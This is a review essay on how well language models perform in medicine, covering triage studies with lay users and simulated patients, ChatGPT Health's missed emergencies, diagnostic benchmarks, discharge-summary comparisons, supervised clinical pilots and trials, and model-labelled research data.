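*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. The study randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

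Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The text also included irrelevant details, such as his degree subject, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

They were then asked which service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right service. Four others had listed the conditions that could explain each case, and an answer counted as right if it named any of these. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

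| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

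The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts the control group's success rate at no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right care. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 responses in each group, a comparison has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points, so the models could have helped or harmed slightly.

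The fall in accuracy on conditions, from an average of 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for participants, probably exaggerates what was lost. A longer list of conditions is more likely to include a right one, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The fall was much smaller for the choice of care, where the models alone averaged only 56.3%. Many participants would therefore have chosen the wrong service even if they had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly.

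People seemed unaware that the models had not helped. Those who had used GPT-4o said more often than the control group that they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions.

### Where the information was lost

Let $m$ be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, and $k$ the share of those in which the participant then names one. Let $u$ be the share of the other conversations in which the participant names one anyway. The share of participants who end up right is

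$$mk + (1 - m)u$$

Across the three models, $m$ averaged 68.6%. Fewer than 34.5% of participants answered correctly, so $k$ cannot have been much above 50%, which means that about half or more of the people whose model mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their answer. This loss was larger than the drop from 94.9% to 68.6% when the models had to rely on people's own descriptions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in just seven of those. A participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One person seems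 to have held back information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it.

A doctor would have asked for the missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study by Hampton and colleagues, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the models in Bean's study had the information needed to produce good questions but no objective that made them ask. Training on text teaches a model to continue the text it is given without teaching it to notice missing information. This explanation is plausible, though the study did not test it, and it fits the finding that GPT-5.4, a much newer model, usually answered incomplete low-risk questions without asking anything.

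The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and Australia's emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

Two people with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The model therefore had a medical reason to answer differently, though Bean and colleagues present the difference as inconsistency. Its advice to the first person was still dangerous, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck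 and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

Participants then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants gave in their answers, 38.7% were on the lists, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Two participants seemed to judge the model as they would a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some participants did better. In a kidney stone scenario, the model misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected it and reached the right answer.

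### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often test chatbots on patients simulated by another language model, because this costs less than recruiting a thousand volunteers. Bean and colleagues checked whether such a test would have revealed the problem. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario.

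The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of the 300 conversations and chose the right care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on the choice of care in one scenario than in another, real participants scored only two or three points higher. The two groups' scores for naming a relevant condition were unrelated.

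Real people also varied far more than the simulated patients, who chose the right care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. This is unsurprising, because one model with one set of instructions played every patient. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge also doesn't remove that knowledge. It can still pick out the symptoms worth mentioning and the best of several suggestions, the two steps at which people failed.

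Simulated users also write differently from real people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations on general, non-medical tasks. Real people revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, and models prompted to act as users revealed much more. Real people also used at least 40% fewer words than any simulator for each part of their request, and a third of their messages only repeated what they had already said. UserLM-2.0, a model built to imitate users, came closest to real conversations. To replace volunteers in a medical test, it would also have to make the mistakes that patients make.

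### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product's advice directly, without human users. They wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. Half of the 60 vignettes had one correct level of urgency, while the rest were borderline and the researchers accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

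They submitted each vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 960 answers. The table shows the 480 answers to vignettes with one right level.

| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
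| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The headline finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from just two cases. Its advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and in five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A peer reviewer pointed out that changing details such as race hardly affected the answers, so the 960 answers amounted to far fewer than 960 independent tests.

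After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right, but these tests ran more than two weeks after the first ones, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Across all six cases, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Neither this figure nor the 52% for the original two cases is an estimate of how often it misses real emergencies, because both depend on which cases the researchers chose. The finding that it missed one dangerous asthma attack almost every time is firmer.

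### Explanations that named the danger

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which in an asthma attack can mean that the patient is tiring and will soon be unable to breathe properly. One answer called this "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", but said the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Other answers cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

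Similarly, one answer correctly identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. In Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026), Ramaswamy said the chatbot seemed to be "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable". A doctor who read these explanations could have spotted the contradiction, but a patient would more likely follow the advice at the end.

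The model missed ketoacidosis in five of 16 answers when it had laboratory results and in none of 16 when it had only symptoms. These numbers are small, but the measurements may have led it to underestimate the danger. In cases that were safe to monitor at home, however, measurements reduced the rate of overly urgent advice from 95.3% to 34.4%.

Normal laboratory results also seemed to affect whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when no laboratory results were provided and in none of the 16 when normal results were included. Across seven such cases, it appeared in only 41 of 224 answers, and no more reliably in the more dangerous cases.

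### Reassurance from friends and family

In the borderline cases, the advice differed from the model's baseline answer 3.3% of the time (8 of 240) when nobody had played down the symptoms, and 13.3% of the time (32 of 240) when a friend or relative had. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give a smaller one:

$$\frac{32/208}{8/232} \approx 4.5$$

The published ratio comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same case. It can be much larger than the raw ratio when a few cases account for most of the changes.

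Ramaswamy and colleagues say that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were. Few of the changes were unsafe, because the researchers accepted two levels of urgency in these borderline cases and only three of the 480 answers fell below the lower one. In the clear cases that needed prompt care, reassurance did not significantly change how often the advice was not urgent enough (13.4% with reassurance and 17.9% without). A relative's opinion can therefore change the advice in a borderline case, but the study does not show that it caused the missed emergencies.

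### Whether the answer format caused the errors

OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health, which it designed for follow-up questions. The researchers told the model to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters, and answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested this objection on five general models. They wrote 17 new cases with the help of language models and presented them in a similar exam format and as ordinary patient messages. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the ordinary messages. They then gave each model the same asthma case 50 times. In 25 runs the model had to choose a lettered option, and in the other 25 it answered in free text. The table shows how often the models recommended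 emergency care.

| Model | Forced choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is strong evidence that the format can create apparent failures, but the article's title claims more than its results support. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the original study's exact prompts on two of the models, and the pattern reversed. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven of 16 answers about asthma and nine of 16 about ketoacidosis. Both models had to choose a letter, so the wording of the case must matter too. When the researchers removed parts of the original prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

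ChatGPT Health itself could not be tested because it was unavailable in Australia. Its underlying model is listed in the original study's log as a version of GPT-5 mini, so results from GPT-5.2 may not apply to ChatGPT Health.

A forced choice may misrepresent a model's advice, but someone has to interpret a free-text reply to work out what it recommends. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models to do this, and a frightened patient might read the same reply differently. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT-5.5's response to a user who wrote only "I feel dizzy". The response contained relevant medical information but mixed several signals about what to do, so a layperson could not easily tell which applied now.

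The two groups also disagree about whether the test made the product look better or worse than it would in real use. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their cases were complete and well organised, so the product would probably do no better with real messages. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real users can answer follow-up questions, and that some chatbots store a user's medical history. The randomised study gives some support to Ramaswamy and colleagues, because its participants could talk to the models for as long as they liked and still did worse than the models did when given the full text. But those models date from 2024, and a model that asked better questions might get more information from users.

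### Results from newer models

Later tests suggest that newer models are often too cautious. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, on 45 vignettes based on real patients. With a simple prompt, they recognised the two emergencies in every trial but gave the right advice in only 13.4% of trials where self-care was enough. Telling them to reason like experienced decision-makers raised this to 29.8%, but they then missed an emergency in 2% of trials. Across all prompts, 88% of the errors overstated the urgency. Such errors can send people to crowded emergency departments and teach them to ignore warnings.

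Some newer models still miss urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in four of its 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. Most of these errors were not severe, but the gap between the best and worst models is large enough to matter to a patient choosing a chatbot.

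These tests update only the randomised study's result for models working alone, because they use cases written by researchers. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on their own, but consider it unclear whether people using them will also do better.

### Participants who were not ill

The participants in the randomised study were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have put in less effort than patients would. However, they had an advantage over real patients because the text in front of them contained every important detail. Someone in pain can say exactly where it hurts, but may be frightened or may not realise that an old illness matters. It is therefore hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

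Some evidence from real patients is encouraging. In 2 Minute Medicine, Cheng (2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of people who used an AI platform to assess their own symptoms. The researchers looked at the care patients intended to seek and the care they actually sought, and found that the platform reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. However, a dedicated symptom checker can guide users through its questions, while a general chatbot often leaves them to decide what to mention.

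## From simulated cases to trials in clinics

Researchers have to test a language model in a clinic to learn how it affects patients' health, because a study of people pretending to be ill cannot measure this. They usually introduce the model in stages because a bad one could hurt someone. The table lists these stages, starting with the one furthest from patient care.

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
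|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether a model can solve a case under fixed conditions | Whether real patients and records would supply the same information |
| Past records | Whether its output would have suited real patients | What doctors would have done with it |
| Supervised use, no comparison group | Whether patients and staff can use it, and whether common dangers appear | Rare dangers, and whether care would have been as good without it |
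| Randomised trial | Whether the model changed the outcome that researchers measured | Other outcomes and other clinics |
| Routine use | How it performs on everyone over months | What would have happened without it, unless some doctors go without |

A later stage of testing is not better in every respect. A trial that measures time spent typing is close to actual care, but it provides less evidence about diagnosis than a good simulation does.

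### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in *Science*. The software, which makes a language model work through a case step by step, found the right diagnosis in 83% of complex cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters why his team had not used an exam: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

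Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive puzzles. Each opens with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils have not improved with antibiotics. The physician or model can then ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis.

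A second language model, the gatekeeper, has access to the full case and reveals only what the player asks for. It refuses vague requests, so a player has to order a specific blood test rather than "blood work". If the published case doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because the player would learn from "not available" that the idea was off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

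The orchestrator has one language model play five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks that the orders are valid. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

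A third language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would stay largely the same. When physicians scored 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the model's score on five and thought it was too low on four of those.

Nori and colleagues also estimated the cost of each work-up, using \$300 per visit plus a US health system's prices for the tests. The 2025 results were as follows.

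| | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | \$2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | \$2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | \$7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, watching costs | 79.9% | \$2,397 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, for highest accuracy | 85.5% | \$7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from the language model itself. The orchestrator added between one and seven points to o3's score, though it added 11 on average across models from several companies. Its clearer benefit with o3 was reaching the same accuracy at less than a third of the cost. Syzov (2026), of the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, reports that much of the improvement in the 2026 data also came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

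### How fair the comparison with physicians was

Physicians in the 2025 version worked alone, without textbooks, colleagues or AI tools, as Medical Economics reported. In the 2026 version, physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and the internet, according to Park (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24. Help from colleagues might have raised the score further. In a hospital, specialists or whole teams usually handle such cases, and Microsoft tested neither. The result therefore shows that the system beats a generalist working alone on cases that a generalist would normally refer. This could still be valuable in a town with no specialist.

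The choice of cases also limits the comparison. Medical journals publish cases that are instructive, and each of these ends in a known diagnosis. None of the patients has a harmless ache that goes away by itself. A system that suspects rare diseases too readily could do well on these cases but badly in a general practice, where serious illness is uncommon and most of its alarms would be false.

Microsoft also tested the system on scenarios from a database of US emergency admissions, where it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. That 33-point gap is smaller than the 47-point gap on the journal cases, so the journal cases probably overstate the system's advantage somewhat. But rare diseases alone don't easily explain the emergency result.

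Exposure to the cases during training may also have helped. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases out of the system's development, partly because many had appeared after the tested models finished training. This safeguard is weaker for newer models because GPT-5.5, for example, may have been trained on cases published too late for o3's training data.

Microsoft built the system, designed the test and ran the comparison. The company also did not measure any effect on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Its next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will test how well the tool triages people in emergency waiting rooms, according to Lapid.

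### The cost of a model's recommendations

Accuracy can hide a large bill. With no instruction to save money, o3 spent 2.6 times as much per case as the physicians.

A higher bill is not always waste, because an extra scan sometimes finds a tumour. But extra tests also produce false alarms. If a healthy person has $k$ independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

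$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This is 14% for three tests and 40% for ten. Each alarm can lead to a biopsy or another referral, and a price list does not include the patient's worry or the injuries that some procedures cause.

The Microsoft results suggest that overspending depends on how developers set a model up. The same o3 model cost \$2,397 per case when the orchestrator factored in the price of each test. But a simulation can only estimate the cost of what a model would order. In a clinic, a doctor may ignore many of the model's suggestions, or order a test that seemed unnecessary until the model mentioned it.

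### Judging output on past records

Real patient records are less tidy than written cases. Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, tested an OpenAI model on the records of emergency patients. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes several people involved, and none thought the findings justified replacing doctors. Adam Rodman conceded that the model would probably have done less well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. The patients were real, but nobody acted on the model's diagnoses, so the study could not show whether its advice would have changed their treatment. An outside commentator in the article called the study "a perfect call to action"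 for trials that follow patients forward in time.

More of this work has been on discharge summaries than on diagnosis. Hospital doctors write these summaries to tell a patient's usual doctor what happened in hospital, which drugs changed and what to do next. They write them in a hurry, often from scattered notes, so a model's draft is compared with a weak standard.

The largest comparison comes from five London sites. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that practising physicians judged 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini against the full patient records. The main question was whether a reviewer would sign off a summary with minor edits or none. The researchers set out to show that the model was not inferior, meaning that its sign-off rate was not lower than the clinicians' by more than a margin $\delta$ that they had fixed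 in advance. If $d$ is the model's rate minus the clinicians' rate, the test requires

$$\text{lower limit of the confidence interval for } d > -\delta$$

The model passed easily, with a sign-off rate 22.2 percentage points higher. Reviewers gave 26.2% of its summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the follow-up plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% for the model and 51.5% for the clinicians.

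The patients in this study had left hospital in 2022 and 2023, and none of them received the summaries written by GPT-4o mini, so it was not a trial in the usual sense, despite the headline. The harm scores are reviewers' judgments of potential harm rather than measurements of actual harm. At least one reviewer was concerned about harm in about a quarter of the model's drafts, which matters if a hospital hopes to send them out without reading them first.

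Earlier evidence was less favourable. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared physician-written and model-written summaries of 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Reviewers who did not know the source rated them about equally overall. The model's summaries were more concise but less complete and more likely to contain errors, though the reviewers judged the potential for harm to be low.

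NYU Langone Health in New York had the opposite result on completeness. Its doctors spent weeks agreeing on what a good account of a hospital stay should contain before they wrote the prompt. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, attending physicians rated the model's drafts more complete than usual and similarly concise. The careful prompt may explain the difference, but the models and reviewers also differed.

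These studies mostly cover short hospital stays. The London patients had a median age of 46 and a median stay of three days, and the San Francisco study included only stays of three to six days. A frail patient who spends six weeks on several wards has a far longer record, so there is more that a model could miss.

Before a model advises anyone, a hospital can also test it on new patients as their data arrive. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes such a test of COMPOSER-LLM, which adds information that a language model extracts from clinical notes to an existing sepsis score. The notes help the system distinguish sepsis from similar conditions. A live test is stricter than one on old records because the doctor may not have finished the note when the system makes its prediction.

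### Google's chatbot and 98 patients

Google has tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on 98 people with urgent concerns at one academic primary care practice. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history and suggested possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat and could stop it.

Nobody had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Most patients completed the conversation, and both patients and clinicians responded well to the chatbot. This is real progress over studies that used actors or written cases, because these patients described their own symptoms and had their own reasons to worry.

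Still, zero stops in 98 chats is compatible with a fairly serious risk. If each chat has probability $p$ of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in $n$ chats is $(1 - p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 98$, the upper limit is 3.0%, or about one chat in 33. At that rate, a public chatbot with a million medical conversations a day would have 30,000 dangerous ones. The true rate may be far lower, but bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

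The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE collected a better history than a nurse or a paper form would have. Physicians supervised the chatbot, which protected the patients but limits the result to supervised use. A hospital would have to remove that supervision to save doctors' time, and the study gives little evidence about what would happen then. The participants may also have been more comfortable with technology than other patients, since they agreed to talk to an experimental chatbot.

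The study aimed to find out whether a larger one would be safe and practical, and its results on that question are encouraging. Google developed the chatbot and ran the study, so an independent repeat at an ordinary clinic would add a lot.

### A pilot with 11 hospital doctors

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a test on a working ward at Stanford Health Care, where 11 hospital physicians used MedAgentBrief, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to draft discharge summaries for ten weeks. They used some of its text in the final note for 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and judged that 88 posed little or no risk of harm. Missing details were the main concern.

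The physicians believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but time logs showed a saving of three minutes at most (Stanford University, 2026). The researchers suggest that checking a draft feels like less effort than writing one. Burnout scores fell, which may be valuable even if the tool saves little time. But all 11 physicians knew they were using a new tool, which could have affected their scores, as could a change in the ward's workload over the ten weeks.

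The number of discharges makes the pilot look larger than it was. Summaries by the same doctor resemble each other, so they carry less information than summaries by different doctors. If each doctor contributes $m$ cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between one doctor's cases, $n$ cases are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With 35 discharges per doctor and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 384 discharges provide about as much information as 87 independent ones. Adding doctors would help much more than adding patients on the same ward, which would help little.

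One of the physicians, Liang, found the drafts most useful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. One draft included a patient's anaemia, which was not the reason for the stay but which the patient's usual doctor needed to know about. The London and San Francisco comparisons mostly left out complex patients with long stays, so the tool may help most for the patients with the least evidence that its drafts are accurate.

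The pilot depended on doctors reading the drafts carefully. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which reviewing doctors missed some of the model's errors before the summaries reached patients. Similarly, in the experiments on wrong advice, even trained physicians often followed it. A hospital therefore can't treat a doctor's signature as proof that a draft is right.

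### Randomised trials

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference in outcome beyond chance comes from the tool. Researchers still have to decide what to randomize. Veeva's *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries* describes a trial that randomizes individual discharges at a university hospital. For half, a model drafts the summary and a doctor may edit it; for the other half, the summary is written as usual. The primary outcome is safety, meaning that the summary has all the important information and nothing false.

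Because the trial takes consecutive discharges from several departments, its doctors cannot reserve the tool for easy patients. But the same doctor may write summaries both with and without the tool and pick up habits from the model's drafts, which would shrink the difference between the two groups of summaries. NYU Langone plans to avoid this by giving its tool to only some clinicians. It will then need more clinicians, for the reason the Stanford formula shows.

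Researchers have already tested other writing tools in trials, including AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with ordinary documentation in outpatient clinics. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that both improved some measures of burnout. Their effect on time was mixed, and both still made clinically significant mistakes.

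Doctors also have to want the tool. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a trial of a generative AI assistant that doctors tuned out, even though burnout was lower. When doctors use a tool in only some visits, a trial that counts everyone in the group to which chance assigned them will find roughly

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share of visits with use} \times \text{effect when used}$$

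If an assistant prevents five errors per 100 visits in which doctors open it, but they open it in 30% of visits, the trial will show 1.5 errors prevented per 100 visits overall. A hospital should expect the smaller figure if its own doctors open the assistant equally often.

### Decision support in Nairobi

Most of these tools write documents, but Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi, built one that comments on the care itself. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its development. Penda's first system used decision trees to show reminders for some common conditions, but fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients. An early language-model assistant improved some care, but it needed to fit better into the clinicians' work. The next version, AI Consult, reviews the record at key points in a visit and warns the clinician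 if something looks wrong. Penda tried to keep warnings rare enough that clinicians would not start to ignore them.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 20 in 100 visits had a diagnostic error without the tool, about 17 would have one with it.

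This is some of the best evidence that a language model can improve decisions in ordinary practice. The patients were real, and the clinicians worked under normal pressure and made the final decisions. The setting also had fewer specialists than Boston or London, which may make a second opinion more useful there.

The raters, however, worked from the written record, which can improve without any change in care, as when AI Consult prompts a clinician to write down a symptom she had already asked about. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. This doesn't show that the tool had no benefit, because most people with a cough or a mild infection recover whatever the clinician does. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study, and Penda had spent years preparing its records and staff for such software. A clinic that only bought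 the same model might not see the same reduction.

### From better documents to better health

Health outcomes are rare in this research partly because they need so many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups in which the average rate is $p$, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1 - p)}{d^2}$$

Detecting a 22-point difference in sign-off, like the one in London, requires about 80 summaries per group if the average rate is 50%. Detecting a fall in hospital readmissions from 15% to 13% requires about 4,800 patients per group, and more if the trial assigns doctors instead of patients. Most discharge-summary trials of ordinary size would therefore miss a two-point fall, even though that would be a large benefit from a better summary.

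Some studies measure something in between, such as what patients understand. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, Cheng (2026) writes that patients who received a plain-language AI summary before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better interactions. Researchers at Stony Brook University found that AI wrote simpler and more concise care plans than doctors did for patients leaving hospital, according to Spangler (2026) in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*. Clearer instructions should help people take the right drugs, but a plan can be simpler because it leaves out a warning. Researchers could check whether the plans help by counting missed doses and unplanned returns to hospital.

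### A model built into hospital records

In routine use, nobody selects the patients or watches each answer. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues examined a generative AI tool built into a hospital's electronic records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that doctors found the tool easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patient records.

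If the 12% applies to each answer and errors are independent, a doctor who asks 20 questions in a shift has a $1 - 0.88^{20} = 92\%$ chance of getting at least one answer with an invented detail. Many invented details may be trivial, such as a wrong date for an old X-ray, and a doctor can catch them by opening the record. Omissions are much harder to notice. If the tool never read a letter in which a cardiologist advised against a drug, nothing in the answer would show that.

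Ease of use may make this worse, since a doctor who likes the tool has less reason to open the full record. To find out whether the tool helps or harms patients, a hospital would need to compare patients whose doctors have it with similar patients whose doctors don't. It can do this cheaply during a rollout by switching the tool on in different wards in random order, but it can no longer make the comparison once every doctor has the tool.

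## Errors that enter medical research when a model produces the data

A doctor can check a doubtful answer from a model against the patient's record, but a researcher who uses a model to label 50,000 records cannot check them all, so the model's mistakes enter the dataset and affect the study's result. Some mistakes only make a real effect harder to detect. Others make two treatments appear to differ when they do not, and a larger dataset then makes the false difference look more certain.

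### What models do for researchers

Much of the patient information a study needs exists only as free text, so researchers use models to turn notes and reports into tables. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, Bosbach, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) gave 23 radiology reports on bones and soft tissue to ChatGPT-4.0 ten times and to ten experienced readers once each, with the same six diagnoses to choose from. The model was right 95.7% of the time and the readers 86.5%, but when the ten answers for each case were combined by vote, the model and the readers both got 22 of 23 right. These were published teaching cases, which the model may have seen in training, and six options are far fewer than a hospital record allows. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* reports near-human agreement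 for GPT-5.2 on a harder test using 100 clinical notes.

Researchers also use models to find patients who qualify for a trial. In *Translating evidence into practice*, Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) adapted a system called TrialGPT to run on a small open model inside a Texas health centre. Of 149 patients, 11 were eligible for the trial. The system found nine of them (81.8%), but with so few eligible patients, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 52% to 95%. It correctly ruled out 135 of the 138 others (97.8%). Two of the three patients it wrongly matched had Lewy body disease, which it misclassified as psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. A human screener who reviewed the 55 most promising patients, including all 11 eligible ones, found only four (36.4%).

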